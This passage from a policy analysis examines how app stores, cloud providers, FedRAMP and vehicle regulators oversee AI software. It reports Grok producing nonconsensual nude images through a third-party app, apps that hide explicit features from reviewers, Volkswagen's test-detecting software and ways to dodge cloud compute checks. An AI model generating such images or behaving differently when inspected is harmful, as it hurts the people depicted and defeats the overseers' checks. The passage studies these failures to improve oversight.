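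The same investigation found a bigger problem for Apple in an iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat. The group uploaded a photo of a woman in a sweatshirt, and a message warned, as the third-party AI rule requires, that xAI might process chats and images. The group pressed "continue" and asked the app to show the woman topless, and it did. The app's developer, Masaki Matsushita in Tokyo, confirmed that he used Grok for image generation and said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content." He tightened the moderation settings, and the app later had a new name and an age rating of 18+, up from 16+.

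So xAI was still generating nude images for another app in the same store while Grok's own app was blocking such requests. The group did not establish that both apps used the same version of the model. But Matsushita responded by changing settings, which suggests that the difference was mostly in the filters around the model. Apple's review of the Grok app did not protect people whose photos were put through Matsushita's app.

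### How many undressing apps the stores carried

The Tech Transparency Project had first surveyed the stores in January. For *Broken Promises*, it searched for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list CNBC supplied. To avoid harming anyone, it used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. It asked image and video apps to undress the women and face-swapping apps to put their faces on nude bodies.

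In April the group used a more systematic method. It set up new Apple and Google accounts, entered seven search terms, and tested the top ten results for each, including ads.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple apps that could undress women | 47 | 18 of 46 in the search results |
| Google apps that could undress women | 55 | 20 of 49 in the search results |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
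| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
| Apps Apple removed afterwards | 27 | 15 |
| Apps Google removed afterwards | 31 | 7 |

The January list covered 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. In April the group tested a fixed set of search results instead of collecting as many apps as it could, so the lower counts are not evidence of progress.

The download and revenue figures come from the analytics firm AppMagic and probably exaggerate the demand for undressing, because they cover everything each app does. Many people who download a face-swapping app only want to put a friend's face on a movie star. The group also used a broad definition in January that included bikinis and other minimal clothing, and it counted some paid apps based on the templates they displayed, without testing them. One of these was Reface, whose lawyer said that Google had investigated the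 app after the January report and found that it complied with every policy.

Reports differ on how many apps Apple removed in January. Apple told CNBC it had removed 28, while the group's report gives 27. MacTech (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the group could confirm only 24, and Android Authority gives 25. The group and the reporters may have checked on different days.

In April, Apple also gave six developers 14 days to fix problems and found no violation in seven other apps, according to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*. With the 15 removals, that makes 28 apps, more than the 18 in the search results. The group presumably found the rest through the store's own search suggestions. For example, when the group typed "AI NS," Apple's store suggested "image to video ai nsfw." Apple's suggestions led to nine undressing apps and Google's to two.

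Three of the Apple searches returned an ad for an undressing app as the first result. Apple sells and places those ads, so it can inspect them and its own search function, even if it might struggle to inspect a model on a server in another country. Apple replied that its policies prohibit adult content in ads, and that it had already blocked many of the search terms and had since blocked more. Google had less reason to be surprised, because 404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows* notes that the outlet had reported on promoted results for such searches in Google in 2024.

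Age ratings were another weak point. In January, the video app DreamFace turned a photo of a woman in a sweater into a video of her dancing topless. It was rated for ages 13 and up on Google Play and 9 and up in Apple's store. In April, the group found 31 undressing apps with ratings that allowed minors. Both stores base ratings on what developers tell them, much as ONC relied on attestation. Google notes, however, that an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings on Google Play.

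Publicity improved some of the apps that stayed. By spring, DreamFace and the Google Play version of another video app, Collart, would no longer produce nude images, though both would still put a woman in a bikini. The Polish developer of a dress-up app released an Android update with stronger filters on January 23, before the first report came out, and said the iPhone version needed more time. Evidently some developers could have added better filters earlier but did so only when their place in the store was at risk.

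### Apps that change after approval

Matsushita says he didn't know what his app could do, but other developers deliberately hide what theirs can do. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes a WIRED investigation into a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. Many of the apps posed as language courses or AI workout coaches. After each download, the app sent details such as the user's location and language to a server, and the server's reply determined whether the app showed its innocent version or its explicit one.

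Bouchaud, the researcher who analyzed the code, found no clear list of what triggered the explicit version, but one trigger seemed to be arriving through an ad on Meta's platforms. An app reviewer wouldn't normally do that, so she would see a workout coach. eClinicalWorks had used a cruder form of the same trick when it built in only the 16 drug codes that the testers would ask for. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, sometimes dozens a week, and its customers could pay through Apple and Google.

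Apple changed its App Store rules in October 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules*). Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers* gives the details. Rule 1.2 now explicitly requires apps to prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. A new rule, 2.5.19, covers apps that misrepresent themselves during review and change after approval.

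Apple says guideline 2.5.19 clarifies an existing ban. Tsai, a software developer, considers this significant and argues that App Review can't defend against bait-and-switch apps, no matter how Apple words its guidelines. He is right about review before release, because reviewers can't see a feature that the server hides from them. The rule might still make it easier to expel developers who get caught.

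Apple also says that last year it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Neither figure measures the share of bad apps that got through. Apple could estimate that share by retesting a random sample of approved apps each month, downloading them as customers do, from different countries and through ads. WIRED's investigation found the network when its apps were already on sale.

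### Commissions, complaints and large developers

The stores may be lax because repeatedly testing a huge number of apps is expensive, or because they want to avoid a public fight with a powerful developer. Both explanations are likelier than the one the Tech Transparency Project suggests, which is that the stores profit from these apps. Each store takes up to 30% of payments made inside an app. Their combined share of the January list's $117 million is therefore at most $35 million over the apps' whole lifetimes, which is a weak motive for two of the world's richest companies.

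Apple and Google both rely heavily on complaints. Apple approached xAI after complaints and press coverage. Google's spokesperson told the group that "when violations of our policies are reported to us, we investigate." Apple says it also rejects and removes many undressing apps on its own initiative. Complaints work well when a product fails the person using it, as when doctors found they couldn't export their records. But the user of an undressing app gets what he wanted and has little reason to complain, and the woman in the photo may never find out which app he used.

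Apple's critics also accuse it of treating large developers leniently. Apple had earlier removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, without a court order. iDrop News accepts that Apple could reasonably worry about the agents' safety, but doubts that ICEBlock was more harmful than Grok. The senators made the same comparison and said that Apple and Google had quickly removed apps like ICEBlock under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. In its letter, Apple denied that it had been inactive over Grok, according to heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*.

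Small developers can face harsher treatment. On January 25, 2026, Apple notified the maker of PhotoMagic, an AI photo editor, that it might lose its account. In *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's forum, the developer blames templates with themes such as "kiss" and "hug." This is only the developer's version, and Apple had accused the company of trying to evade review, which is more serious than poor moderation. Still, xAI got several chances to fix an app that was producing far worse images.

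There is a reasonable case for warning a large developer before removing its app. Removing X would have affected millions of people who never used Grok, and Kraakman counted harm to innocent third parties as a drawback of gatekeeping. The case is weaker for the separate Grok app, where the image generator was a main attraction.

Developers whose apps are removed from the store can still reach iPhone users through the web, as Apple itself points out. In the European Union and Japan, they can also use rival app stores, where Apple applies only some of its rules. In the April 2026 version of the guidelines, these did not include the rules on pornographic material and user-generated content. In its October update, Apple said that it would block apps that facilitate child exploitation from those stores as well.

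### Legal pressure on the stores

The senators had asked Apple and Google to enforce their own terms. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, went further and sent both companies legal demands over 13 face-swapping apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), he argued that the companies were "aiding and abetting" the sale of explicit deepfakes by taking a cut of the payments. He believes they have collected millions of dollars in fees from the apps.

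Apple said it had removed three of the eight apps, was closing their developers' accounts, and had warned the developers of four others. Google said it had already deleted "hundreds" of such apps, including all five that Chiu named.

Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) reports that Chiu gave Apple and Google 28 days and based his case on their payment systems, not on how they moderate apps. If they refused, he could seek civil penalties or other remedies under California law for allegedly knowingly facilitating illegal activity (ChannelNews' *Apple and Google Face Demand to Remove AI 'Nudify' Apps* describes the threat as civil enforcement). A duty that depends on knowledge would give a store a strong reason to act once someone sends it a list, but much less reason to go looking, because whatever it found could count against it, just as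 Prodigy's screening of its users' posts counted against Prodigy.

Brazil's regulations are more specific and already require an 18+ rating for apps with dating features or virtual companions that engage users in sexual or romantic content. Apple has asked developers to declare these features since November 16, 2026, and every app must have a declaration by January 12, 2027. Apple applies the 18+ minimum in other countries too. Neither Brazil's rating rule nor San Francisco's demand would require a store to test the model behind an app.

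## Cloud providers' use policies and security authorizations

The servers behind an AI app often belong to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power over the internet. The three largest in the United States are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. A cloud provider that cuts off an app's servers stops the app for everyone at once, whereas the old version of Grok kept working on people's phones after Apple rejected its update.

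Cloud providers have that power over a huge range of software, but they know little about what most of their customers do, partly because they promise not to look.

### What the policies prohibit

Each company has a general acceptable use policy for its cloud. The AWS policy (2021) has six short prohibitions on matters such as fraud, incitement to violence, child exploitation, hacking and spam. Neither it nor Google's general policy mentions AI, although Google's bans nonconsensual explicit images, which would cover the undressing apps in the app stores.

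The rules on AI are in separate documents. AWS (2025) has a Responsible AI Policy, Microsoft has a code of conduct for business customers, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to consumer and business products that refer to it.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | January 2025 | April 2025 | December 2024 |
| Important decisions about people | Customer must assess the risks and add human oversight, testing and other safeguards | No such decisions without appropriate human oversight | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision, in areas such as health care and hiring |
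| Testing of the customer's app | Required for important decisions | Required for every app, "thoroughly, continuously" | Not mentioned |
| Tracking people | Banned if unlawful | Banned if unlawful, and ongoing surveillance needs the person's valid consent | Banned without consent |
| Sexual content | Banned if it shows people without their consent or involves minors | Banned if explicit | Banned if explicit |
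| Exceptions | None listed | Testing, and building safety systems | Education, science, art and similar purposes, or a substantial public benefit that outweighs the harm |

Microsoft's code is by far the most detailed. Customers can't use the company's AI to infer people's emotions from their faces, run erotic chatbots, or recognize faces for US state or local police. They must also limit what their apps accept and produce, tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give users a way to report problems.

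A certifier of AI products might well choose similar criteria. But Microsoft's customers don't have to submit test results or even sign a declaration that they ran any tests, so this arrangement is weaker than the attestation that ONC accepted from makers of health record software. Microsoft asks customers to comply with the code "in good faith" and can cut off those it decides have not.

These rules do little to ensure quality, as the tool that drafts replies to patients shows. AWS counts medical advice as a consequential decision, so the tool's maker would have to assess the risks, test the tool and provide for human oversight. AWS's service terms also say that its AI services are not medical devices and are not intended to make clinical decisions by themselves (AWS (2026)). A company that ran some tests and had a doctor approve each draft would probably satisfy all three providers, even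 if the drafts often left out the advice to call the clinic.

### Several contracts at once

Suppose the tool's maker uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many developers. The maker has to accept AWS's general policy, AI policy and service terms. It also has to accept a contract with Anthropic, which AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* identifies as the seller of Claude on Bedrock.

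Under the August 2025 version of that contract, the customer and its users must follow Anthropic's usage policy. The customer must also answer reasonable requests to verify its identity and how it uses the model. If one user breaks the policy, Anthropic can suspend the customer's access. So if one nurse misused the inbox tool, it could in principle stop working in every hospital that bought it.

The hospital has signed neither contract, so the tool's maker has to pass the rules on through its own terms. Some software companies do this by listing other companies' policies. IPsoft requires customers who use its AI features to follow the terms of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and warns that these may duplicate its own policy. Its list mentions PaLM, a model line that Google has since replaced with Gemini. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) is a one-page table of links to the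 policies of Microsoft, OpenAI and AWS.

Such lists at least tell customers whose models might be involved. They also have to change when the model changes. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models on Bedrock, and the additional terms for those models are their published licenses. If the tool's maker replaced Claude with Qwen, Anthropic's usage policy would stop applying to the tool, but AWS's policies would still apply.

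A model developer may also be unable to see whether customers are following its rules. AWS can tell the developer about a customer's use of its model but cannot share the customer's content. Anthropic, for example, would have to rely on AWS's monitoring, the customer's answers to its questions, or complaints.

### Renting a computer and renting a model

AWS's AI policy applies to AI services "that we provide," including other companies' models. A customer can avoid those services by renting ordinary machines with AI chips and running a model on them from its published weights. AWS's general policy and the model's license still apply, but the AI policy's rules on medical advice and human oversight do not appear to.

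The provider of those machines knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long. It can't tell from the bill whether the customer is running a chatbot or a weather simulation, or which chatbot it is. AWS can ask for materials to check that a customer is complying, and if it reasonably believes that the customer's content breaks the rules, it can ask the customer to remove it. After two business days AWS can remove the content itself, or sooner if the content is illegal or threatens its services. These steps all depend on AWS having some reason to suspect the customer.

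When the cloud provider offers the model, requests pass through software the provider controls, so it can check them automatically. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, monitoring varies by model. For most OpenAI models, AWS uses classifiers to flag traffic, then keeps the flagged traffic for up to 30 days and analyzes it automatically. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Some large customers are exempt from this retention until the end of 2026.

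Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar system, in which classifiers check for violations and Google may log prompts that seem to need investigation. AWS also monitors customized versions of Amazon's Nova models that customers build and run on SageMaker, its model-hosting service. These checks are automated, and no person reads the traffic (AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*).

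These systems look for abuse, such as requests for violent or sexual content. They would not flag a polite draft that tells a dizzy patient not to worry. They can also flag legitimate work. AWS acknowledges on its public sector blog that its safety mechanisms can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need, and gives the examples of police analysts reading threats and health workers processing notes about patients in crisis.

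### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit. The case is the best public evidence of how a cloud provider enforces its terms against a large customer.

Microsoft had already investigated once, after employees and others raised concerns about reports that the Israeli military was using its Azure cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. That May, Microsoft (2025) said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken the company's terms. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

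On August 6 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, was using Azure to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The project began after a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive. People in the unit described its ambition as "a million calls an hour," according to a later Guardian report, carried in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a data center in the Netherlands.

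Nine days later, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The reviewers read Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open anything the ministry had stored. Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company respects its customers' privacy and does not access their content in this type of investigation.

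The records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On September 25, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, and the company continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

Microsoft presumably had the storage bills in May too, but a bill shows how much data is stored, not whether the data are phone calls or satellite photos. The Guardian's sources knew what the files were, and Smith acknowledged that some of those sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

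Some of Microsoft's own staff may have known as well. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes engineers in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, working directly with the unit to build a separate, secure area of Azure. It argues that the first review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least." If so, Microsoft's problem was not only technical, since an investigation that relies on interviews will fail if the people who sell and maintain the service have a reason to protect the customer.

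Microsoft's refusal to read the files limited its review. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the military data, so the review could not establish exactly what the unit had stored. The refusal still seems right, because hospitals and banks use the same cloud, and few would stay if a newspaper report were enough for Microsoft to open their files. For sensitive contracts, it would be better for the customer to agree in advance to inspection by an independent auditor if serious allegations arise.

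Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The ministry also had the simpler option of switching providers. The Guardian's sources said the unit moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft cut off the services, and planned to transfer it to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the Guardian's request for comment. AWS bans unlawful tracking and monitoring with its AI services, but the general policy that covers storage has no specific rule on surveillance, only bans on illegal activity and violating others' rights.

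Lawfare, a publication on national security law, took the episode as evidence that private companies can now limit state surveillance. Microsoft did limit the unit's use of its own services, which made the unit's work less convenient, but it is not known whether the surveillance itself shrank.

Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, look more closely at how it manages employees' security clearances abroad, and periodically review how its policies apply as circumstances change. It also promised employees better guidance and a new channel where they can report concerns anonymously. The reporting channel could well be the most useful change, because Microsoft's first review missed information that some employees apparently had. None of the changes gives Microsoft a new way to see what customers do.

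### Cloud providers as intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues propose giving cloud providers a formal role in regulating AI. They argue that training a leading model takes so many chips that most developers rent them, and that relatively few companies can supply that many. A government could therefore observe much of the world's large-scale AI development through those companies.

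Under the proposal, providers would secure the models and data on their machines against theft. They would record who their largest customers are and how much computing each one uses, and give the government the information the law requires. They would verify some of what customers tell them, such as whether a job is training a new model or running an existing one. If a customer broke the rules, the provider could limit or end its access.

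A provider could do much of this without reading the customer's data. It can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the fraction of that speed the job achieves, and the time it takes. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of full speed, perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's vetoed bill after about 290 days. Patterns of chip use and network traffic also help distinguish training from other work, because chips training one large model exchange a lot of data with each other.

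This method is much better at detecting the training of a huge model than the changes that would affect a hospital. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, or word fragment, of data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens would therefore take about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight of the same chips could do in under four hours. A provider looking for giant training runs would not notice, and it could not tell from the amount of computing whether the model's advice had become worse.

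The privacy objection is that even records of chip use can expose trade secrets, such as when a company is training its next model. Heim and colleagues treat the balance between confidentiality and oversight as a central problem, and prefer information that providers largely have already. The Microsoft case suggests a limit to what this information can show. Counts of operations or terabytes can reveal large-scale activity, but enforcing a rule about purpose, such as a ban on mass surveillance, requires other evidence.

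A second worry is market power. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and all three develop their own models. Making them report on and police their customers would give them sensitive information about competitors and an excuse to treat them badly. They could also afford compliance more easily than a small cloud company could. A regulator could reduce the risk by collecting reports itself, setting narrow grounds for cutting a customer off, and letting customers appeal to someone other than the provider.

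A developer could also avoid a cloud provider's checks by dividing its training among several providers so that none sees the whole job, using a foreign provider, or buying its own chips. Central records would help with divided training, and Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation essential for dealing with foreign providers. Avoiding the checks is harder for a company that needs 100,000 of the newest chips than for a hospital supplier that needs eight, so the proposal is much better suited to controlling the largest developers than to checking ordinary AI products.

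### US rules on who rents the chips

The United States has been trying to require identity checks for cloud customers since January 2021, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules to implement both Trump's 2021 executive order and Biden's later one. Cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including their names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses, and to certify their procedures to the department each year. Providers objected to the cost and to the risk of losing foreign business. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed part of the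 basis for the reporting duty, but left his own in place. By the start of 2026, the department had not issued a final rule.

Identity checks make it harder to rent servers under a false name, but they would not have helped Microsoft, which knew who its customer was.

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can still rent the same chips in a data center outside China. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that providers may need a license if they know that a customer from China or certain other countries will use the chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning does not cover most commercial use.

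The Remote Access Security Act would extend the government's export control powers to cover access over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It then still needed the Senate's approval before the current Congress ends in January 2027. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licenses for some remote access, but the department would have to decide which chips, customers and uses to cover. The bill is meant to control who can use powerful chips, and it sets no standard for the models that permitted customers run on them.

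### What FedRAMP tests

The policies above are contracts, and nobody has to check that a customer complies with them before the customer starts work. The US government does require the cloud services it buys to be assessed. It started the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in 2011 so that each agency would not have to assess the same service from scratch.

FedRAMP has traditionally sorted services into low, moderate and high levels by how much damage a security failure would do. It requires 156 security controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high, drawn from a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls cover matters such as who can log in, how the provider encrypts data, what it logs, how quickly it fixes known weaknesses, and how it responds to a break-in.

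The provider documents how it meets each control, and an independent assessor tests whether it does, usually by examining records, interviewing staff and trying to break in. An agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and other agencies can reuse the evidence in their own decisions. The provider must keep scanning for weaknesses and undergo further assessments each year. Since 2025, FedRAMP has been developing a faster route, 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

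This is a more serious examination than anything ONC required for predictive tools, because an outside assessor tests the product before approval and checks it again afterwards. But the assessors have a conflict of interest, since the cloud companies choose and pay them, much as makers of health record software pay their certification bodies.

### How FedRAMP covers models

A FedRAMP authorization applies to everything inside a defined boundary, which includes the machines, software and services that handle government data. AWS, Microsoft and Google have all put services that offer AI models inside such boundaries. Since 2025, federal agencies have been able to use Claude through Bedrock at FedRAMP's High level, in the part of AWS's cloud reserved for government work. Claude benefits from Bedrock's security controls, such as logins and encryption, and doesn't need a separate authorization.

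A software company that rents authorized AWS machines to run its own AI product can rely on AWS's controls for the building and the hardware, but it still needs an authorization for the parts it built.

Adding or replacing a model may require very little review. Providers used to need approval before making a significant change, but under a process FedRAMP introduced in 2025, they can often notify agencies instead. If government data doesn't reach any new service, FedRAMP treats adding a model to an AI service it has already approved as an "adaptive" change, which the provider can report after making it. A new AI feature that uses government data in a different way, such as for training, is a "transformative" change, which requires advance notice.

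That distinction makes sense for security, because replacing one model with another adds little risk of a leak if both run on the same locked-down servers and neither sends data elsewhere. But the two models may give very different answers to the same patient, and the FedRAMP process does not assign anyone to compare them.

Providers can also offer unfinished models. Google normally forbids commercial use of its generative AI previews, but its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempts some models on its main cloud AI platform, including Gemini 3 Flash. Whether an agency can use a particular preview depends on what its authorization covers, but the security assessment would not show that the model was ready for the agency's task.

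### Why a secure model can still be a bad one

Suppose a veterans' hospital runs the inbox tool on a FedRAMP High service. The authorization gives the hospital good reason to believe that the provider encrypts patients' messages, restricts access to them and would notice many kinds of intrusion. It isn't evidence that the drafts are accurate, because the service could meet all 410 controls even if the model told every patient they were fine.

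FedRAMP's priorities for AI have also mostly concerned security and administration. When it began fast-tracking chatbots for federal workers in August 2025, it asked for features such as a single login, control over each employee's permissions, and a guarantee that the company would not train on an agency's data without permission. Agencies need these features, but the features don't help them judge whether a chatbot is reliable.

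Some security controls affect a model's behavior indirectly. One requires the provider to review, approve and record changes to its system, which could stop an unauthorized edit like the one xAI blamed for Grok's Holocaust denial. But the same edit would have satisfied the control if xAI's managers had approved it.

The government mostly leaves checking the quality of a model's answers to the agency that uses it. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its likely effects, and monitor it afterwards. An agency can test the inbox tool on its own patients' messages, which a cloud assessor can't easily do. The agency would have to repeat the test when the model changes, but the cloud provider's notice might arrive only after the new model has started answering patients.

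## How vehicle and aircraft approval handle changing software

Carmakers also send software updates over the air to cars they sold years ago. Vehicle regulators tie each approval to identified software and require the carmaker to judge whether an update still fits that approval. Aviation engineers have developed a different method for software that is too complex to test fully. They certify a set of limits on what the software can make the aircraft do, and leave the software itself uncertified.

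### Regulation 156

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a company can't sell a new type of car until a government authority has approved the design. A testing organization checks a sample vehicle against separate regulations on brakes, steering, lights and so on. This worked well when cars changed little after leaving the factory.

UN Regulation 156 (2021) sets rules for carmakers that later change a car's software. The European Union has been phasing in these rules since July 2022, and the last deadline is in July 2029, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a web page from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency.

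Before a type of vehicle can be approved, the carmaker must get its software update process certified. It shows the authority how it identifies every version of its software, works out which other systems an update could affect, checks that the update suits each car, and protects the update from tampering. The authority also tests a vehicle of that type before approving it, to confirm that the company does what its documents describe. The certificate for the update process lasts up to three years, and the authority can recheck the company at any time and withdraw the certificate. If the certificate simply expires, existing vehicle approvals stay valid.

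For each update, the carmaker must then assess whether the change affects anything the authority relied on, including whether the approval documents need new entries, whether the earlier test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval. The carmaker must record what the update is for, which approved systems it may affect, whether the company asked for approval, and that the update passed its own tests. When a change affects the approved performance or documents, the carmaker notifies the authority, which can either accept that the car still complies or demand a new test report.

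The regulation also created the RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), which links software to an approval. The X stands for the number of a regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so in an example from UL, a testing company, its identifier begins with "RX79" and continues with a number for the version of the steering software. An inspector can read the RXSWIN by plugging a device into the car's diagnostic port. The carmaker keeps a register of all the software each RXSWIN covers, including checksums or hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that reveal whether anyone has altered it.

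UL advises a unique RXSWIN for every version, but Regulation 156 requires a new one only when a change leads to an extended or new approval. If a change stays within the existing approval, the software can keep its number, and only the register will record the change.

The original regulation also let carmakers declare their software versions to the authority instead of using RXSWINs. Under a later series of amendments, carmakers that update registered vehicles need an RXSWIN for every approval they assess in the process, according to UNECE's question paper *UN R156*. UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, hosts the forum that writes these regulations. Its *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) would add software identification provisions to 13 regulations, including those on automated lane keeping and driver assistance.

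Regulation 156 defines software as "digital data and instruction," and it counts a change of configuration parameters as an update. New weights for a neural network would surely count as an update too. A carmaker couldn't avoid the rule by arguing that new weights are data, not code, as an app developer might argue to Apple.

A similar rule for health records would have caught the first change to the inbox tool. In March, its maker would have had to decide whether results from 200 test messages still covered a product with a different model, which they clearly did not.

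### Tesla's November update

Tesla's driver-assistance system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on April 10, 2026, when it was still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reports that the approval followed 18 months of testing, 1.6 million kilometers of European road data and checks against more than 400 requirements. RDW granted the approval under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. The contents list in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) includes a section on identifying software.

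The approved system let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the legal limit, which in principle meant 150 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. Sweden, France and road safety groups raised concerns. Germany said it would support approval across the EU if Tesla cut the margin to 10% and changed the product's name.

Tesla's engineers made both changes. The new software caps the margin at 10%, resets it to zero whenever the car starts, and leaves other speed-related functions off by default. The system now appears as Tesla Assisted Driving on the screen and in the manual.

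Tesla then asked RDW to approve the changes, and RDW announced its approval on November 3 (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW found that the update would not harm how the system worked or how the car drove, and would not have unintended effects. The original approval still applied under the same conditions, so RDW did not amend it. RDW informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted the Dutch approval.

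Tesla is sending the update wirelessly to cars with its HW4 computer, a step that Regulation 156 also covers. Before installation, the carmaker must be able to tell the owner what the update is for, what it will change and how long it will take. The car must have enough power to finish the update or recover from a failure. If installing the update during a drive could be unsafe, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive the car until installation finishes. If installation fails, the car must return to the old version or enter a safe state. Afterwards, the owner must be able to find out whether the update succeeded.

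Because RDW did not change the approval, Tesla would not have needed a new RXSWIN under the original text of Regulation 156. A car that could exceed the speed limit by 50% might therefore carry the same RXSWIN as one that couldn't. An inspector would have to compare the cars' software versions with Tesla's register to tell them apart.

RDW approved further restrictions on November 16, including a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, 2026). EU governments may vote on the system on December 15, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Approval would need at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population.

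RDW presumably knew about the 50% margin when it approved the system in April. Even when regulators know exactly which software a car runs, they still have to decide whether to let it speed. In this case, other governments' votes seem to have changed the product more than the version controls did.

### Relying on the carmaker

The carmaker is the first to decide whether an update affects the vehicle's approval. If it wrongly decides that an update doesn't, the authority may never learn of the change unless it audits the records or something goes wrong on the road.

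Even an accurate record of versions can't expose software that was designed to cheat from the start. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Checking the software's hash would have confirmed only that the cars were running the software Volkswagen had installed. eClinicalWorks had cheated on its certification test in a similar way.

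The doubts about Tesla are less serious. In June 2026, Reuters reported that the company had given RDW and Swedish regulators its own safety statistics, which independent researchers called misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had provided misleading data (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*).

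Reuters also obtained emails in which Tesla pushed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). The emails are not evidence that RDW gave in to the pressure. But nine other countries had relied on RDW's judgment instead of repeating the whole review, so any mistake it made would have affected their roads too.

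### When a carmaker retrains the software

An update that caps a speed setting is among the easiest to assess. Retraining a neural network is much harder to assess because it can alter millions of weights at once. Retraining a network to recognize electric scooters better may also unintentionally change how the car brakes for bicycles. A careful carmaker can't assume that its old test results still apply to the retrained system, so it has to rerun many tests.

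UN officials and the car industry have broadly accepted that certified AI software should not change significantly without further approval. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents, record that a French expert welcomed the principle that software should be validated "and then frozen." An expert from the UN's telecommunications agency suggested considering a general ban on features that learn while in use. Minutes of another meeting, also on GlobalAutoRegs, record that the carmakers' international association agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval needs approval before deployment.

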